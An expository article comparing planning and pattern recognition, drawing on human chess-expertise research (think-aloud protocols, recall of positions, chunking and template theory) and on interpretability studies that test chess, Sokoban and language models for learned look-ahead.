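# What Human Chess Expertise Research Teaches About Telling Planning from Pattern Recognition in AI

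## How does planning differ from recognising a pattern?

A chess player can find a good move by recognising a pattern or by planning. In the first case, the position resembles others the player has seen, and the player draws on what has usually worked in them. In the second, the player imagines how the opponent would reply to different moves and compares the resulting positions. Psychologists have argued over how much experts rely on each since the 1940s, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to describe their thoughts while choosing a move. Researchers now ask the same question about neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Some of these networks play chess very well, though nobody wrote the rules they use to choose moves.

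A chess move alone does not show whether the player planned it or recognised a pattern. A master who sees a mating combination at a glance and a beginner who works it out over twenty minutes play the same move. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), a review of the human research, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues point out that planning is an internal process that no one can observe directly. Psychologists mostly infer it by fitting a computational model to people's choices and checking how well the model predicts them.

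### A mate in three plies

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use a puzzle that shows the problem well. Chess notation names each square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8. White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. The black king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White's only winning move is to put the knight on g6, which gives check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This moves the pawn off the king's column, so the rook can move to h4 and give checkmate.

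The line is three plies long, where a ply is one move by one player. Chess players often count a move and its reply as a single move, but Jenner and colleagues call each ply a move. Because both sides play their best moves, the line is also the position's principal variation.

Pattern recognition means choosing or judging a move because the present position resembles earlier ones, without working out what follows. An agent that relies mainly on pattern recognition (a recogniser) could find the knight move without representing the pawn's capture or the rook on h4. Its past games might contain many positions with a king on h8, an enemy piece covering the escape square g8, a rook free to swing to the h-file and a knight within reach of g6, and the knight sacrifice often won in those positions. The present position has the same features, so the agent gives the move a high score.

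A planner reaches the same move by working through what follows it. It imagines the knight move, sees that only the pawn can answer the check, updates its picture of the board and then tries the rook on h4. The king has no free square, and no black piece can take the rook or block its check. The line wins, so the planner plays the knight move.

Adding a black bishop on d2, far from the king but with a clear diagonal to h6, prevents the mate. The first two plies go as before, but when the rook reaches h4, the bishop moves back to h6 and shields the king, and White has given away a knight. The corner looks the same, so a recogniser that has stored only the pattern around the king still plays the knight to g6. A planner that follows the line far enough finds the bishop's reply and looks for another move.

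One altered position is weak evidence, though. The planner might stop a ply too early and make the same mistake, and the recogniser might have seen enough of these bishops to treat them as a warning sign that lowers the score of the knight move. The two differ in how well they handle new cases. The planner works out the block from the way bishops move, so it should also cope with a black knight on g2 that guards h4, even if it has never seen one there. The recogniser has to learn that exception separately. This difference is a matter of degree, because a network might learn a rule for blocked rook checks on the h-file, for those on any file, or for blocked checks of every sort. As such rules get broader, they begin to look like a general procedure for working lines out.

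Jenner and colleagues produced such alterations automatically. They added or removed a pawn, or moved one other piece, and kept changes that cut a strong network's probability for the old best move to below 10 per cent but barely affected a much smaller network's output. In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6, on the path between the rook and the king. The small network stands in for shallow rules of thumb, but imperfectly, since it may simply have learned fewer patterns than the large one.

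### Look-ahead, search and planning

Three further terms, look-ahead, search and planning, need separating because researchers establish them with different evidence. Look-ahead, the weakest of the three, means that the agent represents at least one future move and uses it to choose the present one. Search means generating possible future moves and replies and comparing where they lead. Planning means forming possible sequences of actions, judging them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result.

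An agent that plays the knight to g6 to prepare the rook mate is looking ahead, whether or not it has compared that line with any other. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *38.3*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, that the experiments do not distinguish between two procedures. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for moves that would prepare it, or it might go through candidate moves and work out what would follow each. Jenner and colleagues therefore claim that their chess network looks ahead but leave open whether it searches. However, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs that the same network considers more than one line.

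For planning, the most usable test comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. They set three conditions:

- the agent forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
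- the plans influence what it does.

An agent can fail any one of these conditions and still play well. The recogniser in the knight puzzle fails the first because it represents nothing beyond the immediate move. An agent that always pictures the rook landing on h4, whether or not there is a bishop, fails the second because it has a plan of sorts but does not evaluate it. A network might fail the third by holding information about its own next moves without using it to choose the current one.

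Checking whether a network meets these conditions requires looking inside it. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information, such as the square a box will move to next, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers use an intervention, changing the internal activity to see whether the network's choice also changes. Bush and colleagues used probes for the first condition and interventions for the third. The second condition, evaluation, is the hardest to establish. They tested it by watching decoded plans change over time and looking for cases where the agent dropped a bad route for a better one, and they describe this evidence as qualitative.

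Bush and colleagues' definition of planning stays close to older ones. Classical AI research treated planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, which makes it possible to ask whether an ordinary network plans. But a very rich set of learned associations could also meet this looser requirement, so the evidence on evaluation is especially important.

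The definition also covers only planning at the moment of choice. Many agents benefit from search during training and then act without searching. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the output of searches that an earlier version had run. Training a network to give immediately the answers that a search program would reach slowly is called amortised planning. Such a network may play the knight to g6 because a search once found similar moves, much as a player may know a trap from a book whose author did the calculating. This does not make the network a planner under the three conditions.

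Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a different test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, for models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They say that a model plans if it encodes a later token early on, and if suppressing that encoding changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way and removes the later token from the output. If the encoding matters only just before the token appears, they call the process improvisation. One of the prompts they use is the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Earlier researchers had found that "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line, and that suppressing "rabbit" turned a line about a starving rabbit into one about a powerful habit. Google's small Gemma-2-2B also produced a rhyming line, ending in "habit", but Nainani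 and colleagues found nothing in it that met their test. The test detects what is called look-ahead in chess. It resembles the first and third conditions of Bush and colleagues but has no counterpart to the second, since a model can pass it without weighing one ending against another.

### Why no planner can search everything

Search is reliable, but a good planner cannot use search alone because the number of sequences it would have to examine grows too quickly. An agent that makes N decisions in a row with K options at each has Kᴺ possible sequences. De Groot estimated that a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. Three plies, the length of the knight combination, therefore give 30³, or 27,000, sequences. Ten plies give about 590 trillion, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need almost a week. Twelve plies would take it about seventeen years.

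The number of possible chess games is too large to have any practical meaning. The Spectator's *its a knockout* retraces the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 estimate. One move by each side gives about 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 1,000, or 10³. A typical game has forty such pairs of moves, so there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games.

A planner therefore has to leave out almost everything, and it has to choose what to leave out before working out the consequences. It does this by recognition, which it uses both to pick the lines worth following and to judge the positions where it stops. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) already described both uses. Its "Type A" program follows every line to a set depth, then scores the final position with a rough formula because the game is not over. Its "Type B" program follows only selected lines. The knight puzzle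 shows how much work selection can save. A player who looks at checks first considers the knight move early, and because the check allows only one reply, the 30 branches at the second ply shrink to one.

Even a search method that discards nothing of value depends on good guesses about which moves to try first. Alpha-beta pruning, which the chess computer Deep Blue used, stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined, which leaves the final answer unchanged. When the program tries the best moves first, a ten-ply search with 30 options per ply examines around 50 million final positions instead of 590 trillion. This reduction largely disappears if it tries the worst moves first.

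Modern chess programs combine the two processes in different proportions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) sorts them into three kinds. The classical kind, which includes Stockfish, is built around a search program, ordinary code that explores future positions. Stockfish now uses a neural network to score those positions. Leela Chess Zero, an example of the second kind, pairs a search program with a policy network, which gives each legal move in a position a probability. Its search program, Monte Carlo tree search, follows many lines and divides its computation between promising moves and neglected ones. The third kind, which includes Google DeepMind's chess network, works from the current position with no separate search program to explore the moves ahead. Each run of a network from input to output is called a forward pass and has a fixed number of computing steps.

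A chess program's strength is usually given as an Elo rating, a number computed from results against rated opponents. A player rated 200 above an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent of the available points. In April 2026 Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a list for computer programs. DeepMind's network reached 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess. These ratings come from different pools of players, so the differences between them don't measure how much search adds to playing strength. A network without a search program may also do more than recognise patterns, since something like look-ahead might take place within the forward pass.

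### Searching a few steps, then trusting experience

The simplest way to combine the processes is to search to a limited depth and then fall back on a learned judgement. For chess it can be written in two lines. Let v(s) be the learned estimate of how good position s is for the player about to move, and let V(s, d) be the estimate after a search of d plies:

V(s, 0) = v(s)

V(s, d) = the largest value of −V(s′, d − 1) over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach

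The minus sign reflects that what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. At depth zero, the agent relies on recognition alone. As the depth d grows, its choice of move depends more on search, and if it searched every line to the end of the game, the learned estimate would not affect the choice.

Suppose v only counts pieces, and the rules of chess determine whether a position is mate. In the knight puzzle, a two-ply search rejects the winning move because it stops when White is a knight down. A three-ply search finds the mate. With the black bishop on d2, three plies are enough to show that the rook's check is not mate, and a fourth shows the bishop blocking the check. A better v could make up for less depth. An agent that recognises the danger to the king after the pawn's capture needs only two plies to choose the knight move.

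Psychologists have proposed much the same arrangement for people. Under the plan-until-habit scheme, which Kuperwajs and colleagues review, a person simulates some steps ahead and then relies on values learned from past experience instead of simulating further. Deeper simulation is more accurate but takes more time, working memory and metabolic energy, according to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*. Under the scheme, a person therefore simulates further only when the expected gain justifies the delay, which depends on whether new information could change the decision. The scheme reproduces findings from experiments outside chess that people plan less deeply under time pressure and gradually shift from planning to habit with training.

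The two-step task, a laboratory game with two choices in a row, also suggests that people mix planning with habit. Each first choice usually leads to one set of options and occasionally to another, and the second choice may bring a small payment. If a payment follows one of the rare transitions, a habit learner repeats the first choice because it was rewarded, while a planner switches because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the options that paid. The original experiment found that people do some of both. Later researchers have disputed this result. Some argue that a more elaborate form of habit learning can imitate planning, and others that apparent habit can come from planning with a mistaken picture of the task. Chess is much more complex than this task, so a strong move is open to even more competing explanations.

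For both people and machines, it is therefore more useful to ask how much planning and pattern recognition each contribute to a given choice, and under what conditions the balance shifts, than to ask which of the two an agent uses. The same chess player may repeat an opening from memory, then start to calculate when a bishop on d2 makes the position unfamiliar.

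## What do players' spoken thoughts show about how far they search?

The oldest way to find out how much a chess player calculates is to have the player talk while choosing a move. Psychologists call the record a think-aloud protocol. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) analyses protocols from 1938 to 1943, when de Groot was a psychology student in Amsterdam and an active international player. The work started at the AVRO tournament of 1938, according to KWABC's *Adrianus Dingeman de Groot*. Those who took part included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, and much weaker players. De Groot published the analysis in Dutch in 1946, as his dissertation, and an English translation followed in 1965.

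Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and had to find and play a move as if in their own tournament game. As they thought, they reported their plans, calculations and other considerations as fully as they could. Nineteen people worked on the position that de Groot labelled A, but only five or six worked on each of the others, so most later comparisons rest on a single position. Masters chose better moves, as de Groot expected, but contrary to his expectation, they did not calculate deeper.

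### Turning speech into a tree of moves

To compare protocols, psychologists have to convert what players say into something they can count. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) gives an example from a player rated 2001 who was looking at position A. The player first spends two minutes on general remarks, saying that White has an isolated pawn, the position looks dynamic, and Black's bishop is badly placed. In this first phase, a player assesses the position and notes possible moves without yet working out what would follow. Gobet divides the rest of the protocol into episodes. An episode usually starts with a candidate move, one that White could play immediately, and includes the moves and replies the player names after it. Each position mentioned becomes a node in a branching diagram.

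Over thirteen minutes, the player goes through twelve episodes, covering eight different candidate moves and 52 nodes. The longest lines of the twelve episodes average 3.7 plies. His longest line overall, in the eleventh episode, is nine plies. It starts with the queen to d2 and ends with a knight on g4, and he then judges that Black gets active play on the queen's side.

After all this work, the player chose a poor move, pushing a pawn to b4, which Gobet graded 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. White could have won by taking the knight on d5 with a bishop, but that capture was not among the eight candidates. Searching longer would have helped him only if it had led him to consider that capture.

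A count of 52 nodes represents fewer than 52 different positions, because each return to an earlier position counts as a new node. Players often drop a candidate move, then take it up again and follow it further, a habit that de Groot called progressive deepening.

### Better moves from about the same amount of search

The famous comparison in de Groot's book is between five grandmasters and five experts (strong tournament players below master level), who all worked on position A. The grandmasters chose better moves, averaging 4.8 on Gobet's scale against the experts' 2.6, and decided sooner, after 9.6 minutes against 12.8. But they searched only slightly more than the experts, considering an average of 35 nodes against 31, and their longest lines averaged 6.8 plies against 6.6. These differences in search are far too small to account for the gap in move quality.

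Later writers drew stronger conclusions from de Groot's data than a sample of ten people could support. Herbert Simon and his colleagues built a theory partly on these data, in which recognition cuts search to fewer than a hundred nodes and search does not differ critically between skill levels. But de Groot had mainly compared very strong players with even stronger ones. His weaker group was about 600 rating points above the average player, as Chassy and Gobet (2011) note in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, so the comparison could have missed differences that appear among weaker players.

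The sample was also too small to rule out a real difference between grandmasters and experts. Using the published means and standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in nodes runs from about 27 fewer for the grandmasters to about 35 more. The data are therefore compatible with grandmasters searching twice as many nodes as experts. For average depth, the interval runs from about one ply shallower to about two plies deeper. De Groot gave no figures for average depth, so this interval relies on estimates that the psychologist Dennis Holding later made by dividing nodes by episodes.

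Holding, the main critic of the pattern-recognition account, argued that chess skill rests on search, evaluation and knowledge, and that de Groot's experiment lacked the statistical power to detect differences in search. Holding could cite a 1981 study by Neil Charness, which tested players rated from 1284 to 2004 and found that average search depth rose by about half a ply for every 200 rating points. Charness's strongest players were only about as good as de Groot's weaker group, and Charness suggested that depth might increase with skill only up to a certain level.

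In 1986, Gobet repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels. They worked on position A for up to 30 minutes, and he recorded them on tape. The averages from both studies are below. Class A players are rated from 1800 to 2000 and class B players from 1600 to 1800.

| Group | Move quality (0–5) | Candidate moves | Nodes | Average depth (plies) | Longest line (plies) |
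|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters, 1938–43 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Experts, 1938–43 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Masters, 1986 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Experts, 1986 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Class A, 1986 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| Class B, 1986 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies per 200 rating points, close to Charness's figure. At that rate, de Groot's grandmasters would search a little over one ply deeper than his experts, which is well within the range his data allow. The Swiss groups did not differ reliably in the number of nodes they searched or the length of their longest line.

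Masters and class A players searched the same amount, but masters concentrated on fewer candidate moves. Dividing nodes by candidates gives about 18 nodes per candidate for the masters and about 9 for the class A players. Masters also tended to return immediately to the move they had just examined, while class A players jumped between moves. Masters took 1.1 minutes for the first phase, against 4.2 for class B players. Theories based on pattern recognition predict this selectivity, because a player who recognises what matters in a position has fewer moves to consider. Theories based on search predict the greater average depth, but they also predict more nodes, which Gobet did not find.

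The longest line in the study, 23 plies, came from a class A player, while no master went beyond 14. Gobet suggests that this player could not judge the positions he was reaching, so he kept going until he arrived at an endgame simple enough to assess. A long line can therefore be a sign of weak judgement. In the formula for limited search given earlier, this corresponds to a player with a poor v(s), the learned estimate of how good a position is, who tries to make up for it with a larger d.

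Gobet also tried to separate the contribution of search from that of other factors. A player's rating accounted for 29 per cent of the variation in move quality. After he controlled for average depth, longest line and number of nodes, it still accounted for 18 per cent. He takes this to suggest that other factors, probably including pattern recognition, matter a good deal. That is plausible, but he had no direct measure of recognition, and the 18 per cent would also include the effect of any search that players did not mention.

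### Harder positions, much larger searches

Position A may be too easy to reveal differences between strong players. Someone who judges the final positions correctly can see that White is winning without looking more than nine plies ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, chose complex positions to find out what players do when they need to search further. In these positions, skill strongly affected the depth of search, the number of nodes and the speed of search. For the strongest players, some of these values were ten times those in earlier studies.

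Only four players took part: a grandmaster, an international master (the title just below grandmaster), an expert and a class B player. They had up to 30 minutes for each of three positions. The grandmaster considered an average of 370 nodes per position, the international master 405, the expert 153 and the class B player 88. The grandmaster's figure is about ten times the average for de Groot's grandmasters. He thought for about three times as long as they did and produced nodes more than three times as fast.

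The difference in search depth between the grandmaster and the expert varied widely across the three positions, which the overall averages don't show. In de Groot's position C, the grandmaster's lines averaged 4.8 plies and the expert's 4.6. Depth in that position alone would have seemed to confirm de Groot's finding. In a middlegame position chosen because its solution lies deep, the grandmaster averaged 19 plies and the expert 7.2, and the grandmaster's longest line ran to 39. In the third position, an endgame that calls for wide search, the expert's lines were longer on average, although the grandmaster considered far more nodes.

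Because there was only one player at each level, these results show how much search is possible, but not how much a typical grandmaster does. The players also knew that the endgame and the deep middlegame each had a single solution, which players in a real game never know, and this gave them a reason to keep looking. *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making* (Gobet, 2004) repeats de Groot's finding that grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 continuations before they move. That finding comes from the positions de Groot used, and grandmasters can look at several times as many continuations in a harder position.

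Differences in the players' range of skill and in the difficulty of the positions explain most of the conflicting results. Charness included weak players and found that search depth rises with rating, while de Groot compared only strong players and found almost no such relationship. The difficulty of the positions may also explain a 1990 result that seems to contradict the rest. Pertti Saariluoma gave players ten minutes for tactical positions and found that players of about master level considered 52 nodes on average, while an international master and a grandmaster considered only 23. The strongest players may have stopped sooner because they could already tell how a line would end. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that strong players adapt, relying on rapid evaluation when time is short and searching extensively when the position demands it.

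In the most recent large replication, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), Connors, Burns and Campitelli asked whether chess thinking had changed in the seventy years since de Groot. They recorded six grandmasters, five international masters, six experts and five class A players thinking aloud about two positions. The titled players searched faster than the others, and both groups searched much faster than players in earlier studies. Connors and colleagues nevertheless consider that their findings support de Groot's overall conclusions and agree with the predictions of pattern-recognition models. The difference in speed does little to show whether pattern recognition or search explains expertise because, as Gobet had pointed out, both kinds of theory predict that strong players will generate moves faster, either because they recognise what to look at or because they are better at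 searching.

### Do players keep the first move they mention?

Counting nodes shows how much players search but not whether the search changes what they play. A player might recognise a good move at once, spend ten minutes confirming it and then play it. The protocol would contain a large search tree, even though the player would have chosen the same move without searching.

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes a 2012 experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues. Players had five minutes for each tactical position and thought aloud throughout. The researchers treated the first move a player mentioned as a sign of intuition and used chess software to compare its quality with that of the move the player finally chose. The stronger group's ratings averaged 2194 and the weaker group's 1836.

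In both groups, the moves players finally chose were significantly better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. Overall, players chose the first move they had mentioned only 45 per cent of the time. Vidulich and Tsang report that the stronger players kept it in 73 per cent of the easy positions and 22 per cent of the hard ones, and that the weaker players kept it in 50 and 25 per cent. Even if these figures are assigned to the wrong groups, both groups abandoned their first idea much more often when the position was hard. If the assignment is right, the stronger players had more reliable first ideas in easy positions but were no more likely to keep them in hard ones.

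This is better evidence for planning than the size of a search tree, because the player chose a better move after thinking. It counts against the simplest version of the pattern-recognition account, in which an expert plays the first good move that comes to mind. Recognition may still have played a part after the first few seconds. While following a line, a player may recognise something in a later position that they couldn't see in the first, and the improvement would then come from both search and recognition. A player who keeps the first move may also have searched, since the search may have confirmed that move.

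Some of the apparent changes of mind may not be real, since a player may mention a move first only because it is the obvious one to rule out. The positions were also all tactical, the kind in which exact calculation helps most. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) used both tactical and strategic positions, and asked players for a fast choice, then further candidates, then the move they thought best. Less skilled players had more trouble with the tactical positions than with the strategic ones, especially under time pressure. The 45 per cent figure may therefore not apply to quiet positions, where players choose between long-term plans.

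### What players can and cannot report

All these studies depend on what players say, and people are often wrong about their own minds. In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the standard account of when to trust such reports. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, which is the information currently in short-term memory, but not the processes that brought it there.

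The account separates three kinds of talking. In the first and simplest, a person says aloud words already in mind, as when adding up a column of figures. In the second, a person puts into words something that was not verbal, such as an image of a rook moving down a file. This can slow thinking but should not change its course. In the third, people explain or justify what they are doing, which makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored and may change the thinking itself. A good experimenter therefore asks people to think aloud without asking them why. De Groot asked players for as full an account as possible, including the considerations behind the move, which may have pushed some of them towards explaining.

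Thinking aloud records search fairly well, because a player who follows a line has to keep each new position in mind for a few seconds, long enough to name the move that led to it. It records recognition poorly, because only the result of recognition reaches short-term memory. The player rated 2001 calls a knight move "the first move that comes to my mind", but he can't report which features of the position suggested it. A protocol therefore contains many words about search and very few about recognition, whatever the real balance between them. Alekhine, also thinking aloud, remarked after nine minutes that "in case of time pressure" he would take the knight on d5 with the bishop, as quoted in ChessBase's *The geometry of expertise*. He already had a move and kept thinking, but the remark doesn't explain how he had found it.

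Players can also search moves without mentioning them. A strong player may see a forced exchange of four plies as a single step and name only the first capture, or consider a reply for half a second and reject it silently. The number of spoken nodes is therefore better treated as a minimum. But talking does not seem to have limited players to the low rates found in the early studies. Gobet's masters produced about five nodes a minute, and he speculated that people might be unable to process more than about eight. In the deep middlegame position, the grandmaster Campitelli and Gobet studied produced sixteen a minute while talking.

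Handwritten notes can also make a player's thinking look more orderly than it was, because the note-taker could easily miss a quick repetition. De Groot's protocols come from handwritten notes, while Gobet used a tape recorder. Gobet's Swiss players returned immediately to the same candidate move 3.2 times on average, against 2.4 in de Groot's sample, and their first phase was shorter. Gobet thinks the recording method may explain these differences.

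A think-aloud protocol gives good evidence for two of the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set for their Sokoban agent. Players name sequences of future moves, and they judge where those sequences lead. The third condition is that this thinking influences the choice of move, which is harder to tell from speech alone. The player rated 2001 looked at the pawn move to b4 in his sixth episode, liked it and moved on to other candidates. Nearly five minutes later he returned to it and followed a line into what he feared was an endgame with a weak pawn. He told himself to be careful, decided that he was exaggerating, and played the move five seconds later. The protocol cannot show whether that last line determined his choice or whether he would have played b4 anyway.

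## What does memory for chess positions measure?

Think-aloud protocols record little of what a player recognises, so psychologists needed another way to measure it. De Groot showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Gobet notes that players who describe their thoughts afterwards report very little search in the first five seconds. Differences in recall should therefore come mainly from what the players already know.

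### Rebuilding a position from memory

De Groot showed players positions they had not seen before, taken from master games, for 2 to 15 seconds. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that de Groot's grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces on the right squares after no more than five seconds. The weakest player, at about class A level, barely managed half.

The grandmaster might simply have had a better memory. Scrambled positions, with the same pieces on random squares, test this explanation. De Groot's colleagues had tried them, but no one had reported the results in detail until *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared a master, a class A player and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds. The table gives the average number of pieces they then placed correctly at the first attempt. Later researchers read the figures for scrambled positions off a graph.

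| Player | Middlegame (24–26 pieces) | Endgame (12–15 pieces) | Scrambled middlegame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The master's advantage disappeared on scrambled boards, so it depended on the arrangement of the pieces. On real positions he placed 16 pieces correctly, well below the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's strongest players typically replaced. Chase and Simon attribute the gap to their choice of positions, some of which came from weaker players' games or were taken in the middle of an exchange. On nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles, the master placed 81 per cent of the pieces, the class A player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent. The master recognised the actual game in four of the nine, but did hardly better on those than on the other five.

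These scores also include some informed guessing. De Groot calculated that a player could get more than 44 per cent of the pieces right just by setting up the average position from master games. Chase and Simon noticed that towards the end of a trial their players, especially the master, often seemed to work out where a piece should be instead of remembering where it had been.

### How chunking theory explains recall

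Chase and Simon's explanation is that a master sees a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, where a beginner sees many separate pieces. To find the boundaries between chunks, they filmed the players and timed the pauses between placing one piece and the next. They also had the players copy positions that stayed in view. Players who placed several pieces after a single glance seldom paused for more than two seconds between them, so Chase and Simon treated longer pauses during recall as boundaries between chunks.

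Pieces placed in quick succession were often next to each other, of the same colour or type, or defending one another. Pieces placed just before and just after a long pause had these relations about as often as chance would predict. If the pauses had divided the pieces arbitrarily, both sets of pairs should have had these relations about equally often. Most of the master's chunks were common patterns. Of the 77 chunks in his middlegame and puzzle positions, 47 contained a pawn chain.

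In the full theory, years of practice leave a player with a large store of chunks in long-term memory, each of which takes about eight seconds to learn. When the player looks at a board, a series of quick tests on its features (which piece is on this square, what stands next to it) leads to a matching chunk. The player holds only a label for that chunk in short-term memory, then uses the label to retrieve the pieces when rebuilding the position. Masters and beginners can both hold about seven labels, but each of a master's labels stands for more pieces. Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation of this process to estimate that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

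Chase and Simon's data fitted only part of this account. The master's first chunk in a middlegame position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that all three would recall about the same number of chunks, and the master recalled more, averaging 7.7 against 5.7 for the class A player and 5.3 for the beginner.

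### From a chunk to a move

Chunks matter for playing chess only if they help a player choose a move. Chase and Simon proposed that a chunk can act as the condition of a rule, so that recognising the pattern brings a plausible move to mind. The player then makes that move on an imagined board, the "mind's eye", and recognises patterns in the new position, which suggest further moves.

In the knight puzzle from the first section, a player might recognise a cornered king, with its escape square covered and a knight within reach of g6, and think of the knight check. After imagining the pawn capturing the knight, the player sees a different pattern, a king on an open column with a rook ready to reach it, and thinks of the rook move to h4. Recognition has then suggested both of White's moves, but the player has also followed a line three plies deep. If the black bishop were on d2, the same patterns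 would suggest the same moves, but the player would still have to notice the bishop's reply.

Chunks could suggest moves to both a planner and a recogniser. The two could have the same chunks and rebuild a position equally well after seeing it for five seconds.

### A small advantage on scrambled boards

Stronger chess players remember scrambled positions slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks reported for two decades that experts lose their whole advantage on scrambled material. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that had used scrambled positions, mostly for comparison. The strongest group did better than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's study of three players. If skill made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than twice in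 a thousand times. Most of the experiments missed the effect because it is small and they tested few people. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recall about one more piece from a scrambled position and about five more from a real one.

In the experiments where Gobet and Simon could check, masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did, so guessing more freely does not explain this advantage. Gobet and Simon favour the explanation that a scrambled board contains a few familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, by chance, and a player who knows more chunks will spot more of them. In their simulations, a program that had learned more chunks from real games also recalled more of the scrambled positions.

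The effect also appears outside chess. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts beat novices on randomised material in 49 of 55 experiments, in fields that included music, programming and sport. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. This revision of the textbook result supports chunking theory and is a problem for theories in which experts remember only the overall meaning of a position, because a scrambled position has none.

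### Larger patterns with slots

Two other findings did force a change in the theory. If players held a position as seven labels in short-term memory, another task should push those labels out. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task during the wait. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent, and even looking for the best move in a different position did not reduce it significantly. Players must have been storing something in long-term memory much faster than one chunk every eight seconds.

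Chase and Simon also underestimated the size of chunks, which they assumed held at most six or seven pieces. Their players used real pieces and could hold only a few in one hand, so reaching for more could look like the end of a chunk. When Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer screen, the largest chunks among masters and grandmasters averaged seventeen pieces.

Adding larger chunks to the theory would not work, because an exact arrangement of fifteen pieces seldom recurs, so a player would need an enormous number of them. Gobet and Simon instead proposed the template, a larger pattern with a fixed core and slots for the parts that vary. A template for a common opening might have the pawns and the castled king as its core and a slot for a bishop that can stand on any of several squares. A player can fill a slot in about a second or less. A template can also include typical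 plans and moves, which connects the pieces on the board to the player's broader understanding of the position.

CHREST, a computer program that implements template theory, has reproduced players' eye movements in considerable detail, as well as their recall of real and scrambled positions. The theory also accounts for players' ability to remember several boards shown one after another, since one template may be enough to hold the gist of each. Most players can remember four or five boards, but one player whom Gobet and Simon trained in a memory technique could rebuild up to nine, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly.

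Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, identified chunks without relying on pauses. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two separate attempts. Among 25 rated players, the largest chunks of higher-rated players contained more pieces, as CHREST predicts. Gong and colleagues leave open how such memories could explain large differences in playing strength.

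Researchers also disagree over how much recall depends on familiar patterns of pieces. Lane and Chang argue in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience* that conceptual knowledge also helps. An experiment from 1979 shows that recall also depends on what players do with the position. Players who had only counted the pieces on white and black squares remembered less than those who had judged the position and looked for a good move, unless they knew a memory test was coming.

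### Holding's objection

Dennis Holding, who had questioned the statistical power of de Groot's search data, also objected to the weight that psychologists gave to recall, because choosing a move is a different task from remembering the board. In his theory, SEEK (search, evaluation, knowledge), masters play better because they search more and better, judge the resulting positions better and know more. He thought their knowledge consists largely of general principles and typical positions, much of it in verbal form, and that they do not need to recognise particular chunks.

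Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied to his objections one by one. They accepted that the original theory had made chunks too small and storage too slow, and pointed to templates as the remedy. They rejected his claim that the theory leaves out search, and they were plainly right to do so, because Chase and Simon had written that a master choosing a move "is engaged in a forward search", with recognition supplying moves at each step.

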